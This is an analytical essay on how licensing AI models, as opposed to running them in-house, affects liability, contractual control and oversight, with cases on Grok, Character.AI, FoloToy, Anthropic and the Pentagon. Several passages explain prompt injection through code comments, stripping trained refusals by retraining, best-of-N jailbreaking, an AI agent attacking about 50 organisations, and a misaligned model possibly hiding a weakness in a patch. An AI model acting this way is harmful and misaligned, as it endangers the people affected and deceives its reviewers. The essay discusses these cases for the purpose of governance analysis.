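Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give firms that build on them enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models must also test for severe risks, reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether the provider sells the model to others or builds it into its own products.

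The Act divides duties in more detail for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must design the system to log its operation. The organisation using it must follow the instructions, have a person oversee it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If another firm puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, that firm takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must give it the information it needs. These rules would help meet the need for records, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

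European Commission guidelines of July 2025 set a rough threshold under which a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if its retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Few licensees of a frontier model would reach that threshold. Yet a firm can weaken a model's trained refusals with far less computing power, so it could make a model much more dangerous without taking on a provider's duties. If the modified model injures someone, the liability directive may still apply to the firm, because the directive's test is whether the modification substantially affected safety.

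### American laws on large developers

American states have concentrated on the largest developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for that approach over rules triggered by a model's properties or uses. Its main example of a rule based on a model's properties is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research. They also want the rules to cover conduct that has little to do with any one model, such as how the company guards against sabotage by its own staff.

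California's later law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the training threshold but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

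These duties depend on what a developer trained and how much it earns, so it can't push them onto customers by licensing its model. That removes one possible reason to license. The laws also create records, and the Illinois audits will create some that the developer didn't write.

They offer little to the woman in hospital, or to someone like her in California. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state's attorney general enforces it, and the penalties don't compensate victims. The law usually wouldn't cover a pharmacy with a licensed copy. For ordinary harms, Americans rely on older law about negligence, defective products and misleading advertising, and courts are only beginning to apply it to AI.

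### The claims against Google in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came close to deciding whether a supplier of AI technology is liable for someone else's product. ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* reports that Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI, an app in which users talk to AI characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida.

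Character Technologies trained its own model and ran its own app, so it was an integrated company. Google was less directly involved. Character's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbot technology at Google before they left to start the company, and Google later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Garcia alleged that Google had contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to the product.

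In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused Google's request to dismiss the claims against it. She held that Garcia could pursue Google as the maker of a component and for aiding Character's alleged wrongdoing. She also allowed most of the product-liability claims to proceed, as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would make the defendant liable, so Garcia still had to prove them.

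She never had to, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that they had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* says the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases.

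A supplier therefore could not get the claims against it dismissed early by arguing that another company ran the app, which should worry any developer that licenses a model. But the ruling binds no other court, and Google's ties to Character were much closer than a developer's ties to the thousands of strangers who buy access to its API. Because the case settled, no jury heard the evidence about what caused the death.

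### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Contracts can create accountability before a court gets involved. Microsoft was an unusually powerful licensee because it had invested heavily in OpenAI and had the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft later described the board as a check "well ahead of regulation" and said it had reviewed GPT-4.

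Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model posed no great risk, but the companies needed a process people would follow reliably as the technology grew more powerful.

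Information about the breach was poorly shared even inside OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book about the company, reports that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, drawing on an investigation by *The New Yorker*, adds that one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally after a board meeting. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

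Outsiders had even less information. In 2023, after replies from Bing's chatbot alarmed a journalist, Microsoft told Semafor, in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Microsoft did not tell Semafor whether it had later tested GPT-4 there. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft denied to *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had.

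In this case it was clear who was responsible, and people at both companies knew what had happened, but the arrangement imposed no consequence. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, so it was poorly placed to punish a breach, and its chief executive apparently chose not to raise this one with his board. Because the developer and the deployer were separate companies, there were OpenAI staff who could contradict Microsoft's account, but it took years for the public to benefit.

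### Grok and X

Grok is a good test of whether integration makes accountability clear. In January 2026, the AI company xAI trained and ran Grok and owned X, the social network where Grok had a public account. People could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge in images to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok had posted about 312,000 images in the previous nine days. Over the next nine, the total passed 4.4 million. Many users had asked it to undress real women and children.

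*The New York Times* had AI models sort 525,000 of the images, with people checking a selection, and estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period as sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million in total. Its definition was broad and included images of people in swimwear or underwear.

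The sample included 101 sexualised images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives a total of 4.6 million images for the period, which would scale the 101 up to about 23,000. With so few cases in the sample, chance alone could put the figure anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, though even the lowest would be abuse on an enormous scale. The definition used for the sample is wider than the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, so the 23,000 images do not necessarily all meet the legal one, although some commentators describe them that way.

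X took eight days to act. On 8 January it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the volume. About a week later it said it would stop the account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Engadget reports that 29% of the sampled images of children were still on X on 15 January. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Reuters found in early February that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when told the subjects had not consented.

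Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission followed on 26 January. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), gives the main question as whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including in a special report it should have filed beforehand.

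The law treated the integrated company as several services. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act covers material that users share with one another, so it could investigate how the images spread on X. It could not investigate xAI for illegal images made in the standalone Grok service, because nobody else sees a private chat. In the EU, Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. One of the reports had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that the reports should have covered it in either case.

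The investigations have produced no ruling in eleven months. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, records that the regulator has narrowed the case to illegal content and has made no findings. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, the week a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, that the Commission's case would test whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

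xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX and is called SpaceXSI, has blamed users in court for sexualised images made with Grok. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a man who had used Grok to make such images of adults and children. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing the company over sexualised images of her. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), its defence is partly that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that the company built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls.

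Her reply shows how integration can help a claimant. If one company had built the model and an unrelated one had run the account, each could have blamed the other as well as the user. Here the company can blame only the user, and a judge can weigh the user's part against everything else. Virginia and Oregon are making a similar case under consumer-protection law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, reports that they filed the first such suits by American states on 23 November. Both complaints name four companies from the same group, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the totals will depend on how the courts count violations. X's safety team answers that users deliberately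 got around its safeguards.

Integration also left the records with the company that had the most to lose if they were disclosed. Outsiders could measure the harm only because Grok posted its images in public, where an analytics company could collect them. Nobody has published a comparable count for the private app. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without consent. An independent supplier of the image model would have had its own records of the requests, unless its contract prevented that, and a regulator could have demanded them without relying on X.

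### Many defendants, some of them poor

A different weakness of licensing is that more companies may be at fault, and some of them can't pay. Suppose a small app maker and a large developer together cause €10 million of harm. A court finds the app maker 70% at fault, but the app maker has only €1 million. If each company owes only its own share, the victims get €1 million from the app maker and €3 million from the developer, and lose the other €6 million. A company that can't pay for the worst harm it might cause also has less reason to prevent that harm.

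Shared liability can close this gap. Under the Product Liability Directive, the victims could collect the whole €10 million from the developer if both companies were liable, and the developer would then try to recover what it could from the app maker. In the United States, many states limit a defendant's liability to its own share in at least some cases. Shared liability protects victims, but it also makes the developer cover the share of any liable customer that goes bankrupt. Developers would probably respond by vetting customers, requiring them to carry insurance or refusing to sell to small firms.

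Companies can also decide who pays through an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a progress report by the law firm Faegre Drinker, advises manufacturers to ensure that their contracts with component suppliers and distributors allocate risk adequately. But an indemnity from the app maker is worth no more than the €1 million it has. One from the developer would be worth much more, but developers have offered them mainly for copyright claims, as Microsoft did for its Copilot assistants in 2023. Such an indemnity may not cover a customer whose app injures someone.

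Integration doesn't guarantee a defendant that can pay, either. A corporate group can put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts don't normally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. That may be one reason Virginia and Oregon named SpaceX alongside the companies that run X and Grok.

Independent licensees could also improve accountability by complaining about the developer or testifying against it. Anthropic's business customers objected to its 30-day retention rule and won concessions within months, which most individual users could not have done. But those customers were protecting their own data, and they have less reason to speak up about harm to strangers. A customer that depends on the developer's next model may prefer to stay quiet, and companies facing the same lawsuit can settle together, as Google and Character.AI did. A licensee's logs are more dependable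 than its willingness to speak, because a court can order it to hand them over if the licence or the law required it to keep them.

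## Control over how customers use a model

A lawsuit comes after the harm. To prevent misuse beforehand, a developer needs some control over what customers do with its model.

A developer that licenses its model can vet customers and turn some away. It can write limits into the contract and end the contract if a customer breaks them. It can add technical safeguards, such as filters that block requests for malicious code. It can also limit what the user receives. With direct access, a bank's programmer can send the model any prompt and read its full reply. With output-only access, the programmer gets a set kind of result, such as a list of faults in the bank's software, and cannot ask for anything else.

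How much of this control a developer keeps depends mostly on who runs the weights and who designs the product.

| Arrangement | Choosing customers | Contract terms | Technical safeguards | Limiting what the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Developer chooses which staff | Employment rules | Developer controls them all | Developer decides |
| Developer's own products | Developer can refuse any user | Bind the user | Developer controls them all | Developer decides |
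| API | Developer chooses deployers, who choose the users | Bind the deployer | Developer keeps its filters | Deployer decides, within the developer's conditions |
| Resale through a cloud company | Developer and cloud company share the choice | Bind the cloud company and the customer | Developer's filters still apply if the contract requires them | Customer decides, within the developer's conditions |
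| Licensed copy | Developer chooses the licensee, who chooses the users | Bind the licensee, but the developer may not learn of a breach | Trained refusals remain unless the licensee retrains the model | Licensee decides |
| Open weights | Nobody chooses | A licence can forbid some uses, but the developer will rarely learn of a breach | Trained refusals remain until someone removes them | Whoever runs the copy decides |

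A developer can attach contract terms to any of these arrangements, even a free download. But the terms restrain only customers who fear the consequences of breaking them, and a criminal who has downloaded the weights has little reason to fear those consequences.

### Vetting security customers

Anthropic first let outsiders use Mythos Preview in April 2026, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, and controlled its use mainly by choosing the customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. Anthropic later added about 150 partners in over 15 countries and required each to meet security standards.

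When it announced that expansion, Anthropic said it could not simply release the model with filters because, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model with these hacking abilities. Such safeguards are difficult to build because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang both want to know whether the hospital's login page has a hole in it, and the filter's only input is the question.

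The separate Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards for security teams Anthropic has vetted. At first it covered only the company's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page, teams can now also apply to use Mythos 5.1 for advanced security work, and vetted organisations can get Mythos 5.2 through the company's verification programmes.

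Vetting works best when the customers are few and well known. A small water company may need the protection as much as JPMorganChase does, but it may have no security team to apply for access or keep the account safe. Each extra account also adds a password that could be stolen, as the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview showed.

### The argument for sharing only the outputs

On 21 August 2026, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that searches a company's software for security holes. It gave its reasons in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The argument runs roughly as follows:

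1. The greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful.
2. A user who receives only a specific output, such as a patch (a correction to faulty software) or a security alert, cannot steer the model in this way.
3. That user is therefore much less likely to do harm with the same model.
4. Defenders can get much of the benefit from the outputs alone.
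5. Anthropic can therefore share Mythos 5's abilities with many more organisations this way than it could safely trust with the model itself.

Anthropic mostly assumes the fourth step rather than arguing for it, but Claude Security illustrates it. A company's administrator turns the product on, and a user chooses which code to scan. Mythos 5 reads the code and returns a list of findings, each with a category from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. If the user wants help applying the fix, a different tool provides it, using whichever models the company already has. A person must approve every patch.

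The user never types a prompt to Mythos 5 but does supply the code, which can contain ordinary sentences. A programmer could add a comment telling the model to ignore its task and write an attack, a technique called prompt injection. This is made harder by the fact that the attack would have to come back in a report designed for weaknesses and fixes. Anthropic also has measures to keep the model to its task, though it gives no figures for how well they work. The second step is therefore too strong if it means that steering is impossible. Anthropic claims only that the risk is much lower.

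The outputs can also be dangerous in themselves, because a report of a severe, unpatched flaw in a popular program is useful to anyone who wants to break in. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for scanning code that the customer owns, but does not explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. A dishonest customer could download an open-source program, present the code as their own, scan it, and keep the findings quiet to use against others who run the program. Turning a flaw into a working attack takes further skill, which the product doesn't supply but a less restricted model might.

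Companies hire security testers to break into their networks, and a tester often has to carry out an attack to prove that a weakness matters. Output-only access is of limited use to these testers, which is one reason for Anthropic to keep its verification programme as well. The argument for output-only access is also about misuse and largely leaves out misalignment. A misaligned model could hide a new weakness in a patch, and the human reviewer would have to notice it.

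These objections weaken the argument but do not defeat it. A customer who can only request scans has far fewer ways to cause harm than one who can ask for anything, and most companies want their software fixed more than they want to experiment with the model. Anthropic has not yet shown with data how many customers it could safely serve this way.

Claude Security is vertically integrated, but Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products. A partner's customer might receive a list of patches and have no more chance to prompt the model than a Claude Security user has. If this arrangement is safe enough, most of the protection comes from the narrow interface, and it matters less which company owns the product.

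Who owns a product still affects who can get direct access to the model. Suppose ten security firms each serve 1,000 hospitals. Anthropic would have to vet ten firms instead of 10,000 hospitals, but engineers at each firm might have direct access while they build the product, so Anthropic would depend on ten more companies to guard their accounts. Anthropic could also redesign its own product, Claude Security, overnight if someone found a way to abuse it, whereas it would have to persuade a partner to change its product or cut the partner off.

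### Cutting off a teddy bear

Cutting a customer off is the main way to enforce a contract. OpenAI tried it in November 2025 with FoloToy, a Singapore company that sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o model by default. Testers from the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, found that it gave children dangerous advice and would discuss sex in graphic detail. When they brought up "kink", the bear explained the subject and asked about the user's own preferences, according to AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*.

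OpenAI told PIRG it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics* reports. FoloToy also withdrew the bear from sale, but when AFP checked its website soon afterwards, the bear was available again at the same price. The site now listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

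FoloToy attributed its return to "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement", in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. Before the end of the month, OpenAI appeared to have restored the company's access to its models, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. KnowTechie's *OpenAI lets the problematic AI teddy bear back in* adds that the bear now used two versions of the newer GPT-5.1.

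The suspension may have pushed FoloToy into its safety review, although the bad publicity could have done so anyway. The suspension didn't keep the bear away from children for long. FoloToy found another supplier within days, and OpenAI had no control over how the bear behaved while FoloToy used that supplier. Readmitting the company put OpenAI's rules and filters back in force. If a careless customer will sell its product regardless, supervising it may be safer than excluding it. This reasoning doesn't extend to criminals, because a developer gains nothing by keeping one as a customer.

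Vertical integration gives a developer control only over its own product. OpenAI could have avoided the problem of a careless toymaker by making its own teddy bear, but other toymakers could still have bought a model elsewhere.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

OpenAI was far more powerful than FoloToy, but when Anthropic tried to hold the US Defense Department to its contract terms, the customer was the stronger party. The Trump administration and the court documents call the department the Department of War.

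Anthropic supplied the department through other companies. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials could use Claude for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and software from Palantir, a data-analysis company that builds systems for the military. The department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security, since March 2025.

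The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control Anthropic kept. Judge Rita Lin called the company's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot change a model or shut it down once it is in place. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything. The cloud companies and the department test each new model themselves before using it.

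That policy already allowed many uses that Anthropic forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop these two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

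Palantir's role as intermediary worsened the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Soon after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic employee discussed the raid with a Palantir executive at a regular meeting. The executive concluded that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon. Albergotti reports that Anthropic called this account false and said it had held only routine technical discussions. According to the court's order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed to the Pentagon before it took action that the company did not object to the use of its model in the raid.

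The department was worried about its next operation. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) quotes, Under Secretary Emil Michael recalled fearing that the software might go down or refuse a request and leave soldiers at risk. He was also alarmed by how heavily the Pentagon depended on one supplier. The court found no evidence that Anthropic could interrupt an operation. But Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its model, and the military heard Anthropic's questions second-hand, so each could easily suspect the other.

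On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which let the department exclude it from military systems. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

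The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that the ban forced Palantir to replace Claude in Maven, its intelligence and targeting platform, and rebuild parts of the software. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said its products would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment* reports that by May the Pentagon had made agreements for classified work with seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

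Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

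On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a broader law from 2018. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job. The majority held that good intentions don't matter, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

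Anthropic had argued that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. A developer therefore keeps some control after licensing a model. It can't alter a copy that the customer already runs, but it can decide how the next version behaves, and most customers will want that version. This control is slow and fairly visible, since the department tests each version before using it.

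According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still going in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

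The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, worried that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, developers may find it harder to put any limits in military contracts.

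### When the weights or the abilities get out

Anthropic had little control over Claude Gov, but it knew which customer had the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that knowledge too. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay on the AI policy commentary site AI Frontiers, argues in favour of open models. It concedes that people can remove an open model's refusals, "sometimes with trivial ease", and that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model if it discovers a danger after release. These concessions are somewhat more credible because they come from an advocate of openness.

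The essay counts 140,000 published derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 38,000 derivatives of models from the French company Mistral. Most people who alter a model have harmless reasons, such as making it better at medical questions in their own language. But Meta could not give the weights only to people with harmless reasons.

A developer can instead test how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and concluded that even the altered version fell short of the level it classes as high risk. This test is sensible because it doesn't depend on the safeguards holding. But it can't cover every later method of improving the model, and its result doesn't apply to stronger models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is too dangerous to release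 generally with its hacking abilities unblocked, so publishing its weights would be reckless by this standard.

A licensed copy falls between these cases. The developer can pick a licensee with a reputation to protect, forbid retraining and sue if the licensee breaks the agreement. Apple, for example, has a strong incentive to keep Siri's safeguards working. But each licensee that holds the weights is another target for theft, and a stolen copy is as hard to control as a published one.

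People can also copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its replies. The copy doesn't include the filters on the original developer's servers. It learns to refuse requests only if the training examples include refusals, and whoever makes the copy can leave those out.

Distilling a model doesn't require an enormous number of examples. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but a competitor could do the same with another company's model if it collected enough replies.

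Direct access makes it easiest for a company to train its own model on another model's outputs, because the company can choose its questions and read long answers. Output-only access gives it less to learn from, because a patch contains the solution to one problem and little of the reasoning behind it, and the customer can't ask for solutions to a million problems it chooses. Even so, a large enough collection of faults and fixes would help train a model to find faults. A licensee that holds the weights can generate as many examples as it likes on its own machines, where the developer may never find out. Contracts usually forbid training on outputs, but the ban helps only if the developer can detect violations.

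### Other models and other barriers

Refusing a customer achieves less if the customer can find another supplier. FoloToy switched to Coze within days, and the Pentagon signed up Anthropic's competitors within months. A criminal refused access to Mythos could look for another model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

Comparable models appear quickly. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by 5 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities and Chinese developers were racing to catch up. If restricting one model only delays attackers, the value of the restriction depends on how defenders use the delay. Four weeks is enough to fix many faults in a browser, but it is little time for a hospital to secure old equipment.

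The objection that attackers can switch to a competing model is weaker than it first appears, because an equally capable model may have its own filters, account checks and vetting. An attacker then needs one supplier with poor safeguards, so overall protection depends heavily on the least careful developer with a capable enough model. Open-weight models matter most here, however careful their developers were.

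The AI Frontiers essay objects more broadly that the model is only one place to stop misuse. A bank can block a fraudulent payment, and a social network can remove fake accounts. A person who gets instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence. That check works regardless of which model, if any, the customer used.

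This is a good argument for checking DNA orders, but such barriers differ greatly from one harm to another. A biological attack needs physical supplies, which pass through a limited number of companies, while a cyberattack may need only a computer and an internet connection. The equivalent barrier to a cyberattack is well-maintained software, which is partly why Anthropic announced $35 million in credits in August for organisations repairing open-source programs. Those repairs will protect people from attacks that use any model, including models Anthropic doesn't control.

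The essay also argued that the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages, but it appeared in August 2025, eight months before Mythos Preview. Barriers elsewhere are still worthwhile, though the case for relying on them alone is much weaker now that the models have improved.

### The government as gatekeeper

In 2026 the US government began to take over some decisions about which customers get access to models. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June.

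In July the broadcaster CNBC reported a more permanent arrangement. According to its report, as summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the government now had to approve the partners in Project Glasswing and in OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. A new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central body with the authority to decide which partners could use new models (Quartz, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. In its August announcement, Anthropic describes Gold Eagle only as an effort to coordinate software repairs.

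A government has some advantages over a company in this role. It has intelligence about hostile groups that a company lacks, can weigh the needs of a power grid against those of a paying customer, and answers to voters. Having a government decide instead of Anthropic therefore addresses part of Altman's complaint that restricted releases concentrate power in the developer.

But it concentrates power in the government, which buys AI models and in July was fighting Anthropic in two courts. An official could punish a developer by rejecting its customers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House has decided not to publish the framework it will use to vet frontier models before release. If the rules for choosing customers are equally secret, a rejected company won't know whether it was turned away because of poor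 security or a lack of political connections.

Government approval could also change how developers distribute their models. CNBC's reports concerned partners with access to the models. A month later, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 scans to customers on its Enterprise plans, without mentioning any government approval of individual customers. If officials vet only those who get direct access, developers will have another reason to offer their strongest models only through products that return results.

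## What the developer can see of a model's use

A developer can't cut off a customer whose misuse it never notices. Noticing misuse depends on which prompts and replies the developer can read, how long it keeps them, and whether it can link related ones.

The simplest check is a filter that checks one prompt and its reply at a time, blocks them if necessary, and stores nothing. It is enough to stop someone who asks outright for a computer virus. It also works under zero data retention, under which the companies supplying the model keep none of a customer's prompts and replies.

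Some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed separately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't count these attempts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

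To catch attacks like these, someone has to store exchanges and link them. Sessions on one account are easy to link, but linking several accounts takes other clues, such as a shared payment card or internet address. If the accounts are with different companies, those companies must also be willing to compare records.

### What each company sees by default

| How the user reaches the model | What the developer gets | What the cloud company keeps | What the app maker sees |
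|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own consumer apps | All prompts and replies | No reseller involved | No separate app maker |
| An app using Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API | All of them, kept for 30 days | No reseller involved | Its own users' prompts and replies |
| An app using Fable 5.1 through Amazon Bedrock | None | All of them, for up to 30 days | Its own users' prompts and replies |
| An app using a closed OpenAI model through Bedrock | None | Those that a filter flags, for up to 30 days | Its own users' prompts and replies |
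| An app using Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock | None | None | Its own users' prompts and replies |
| An app running a licensed copy on its own servers | None | No reseller involved | Its own users' prompts and replies |

Anthropic's staff can't open stored business conversations by default. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they can't alter records each access. For Fable on Bedrock, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS reviews flagged traffic and doesn't pass the content to Anthropic.

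The app maker sees the fewest conversations but knows the most about the people having them. A pharmacy chain's app, for example, has its customers' names and purchase histories. The developer may see only the key the app uses to connect, so a thousand users can look like one customer unless the app maker labels them.

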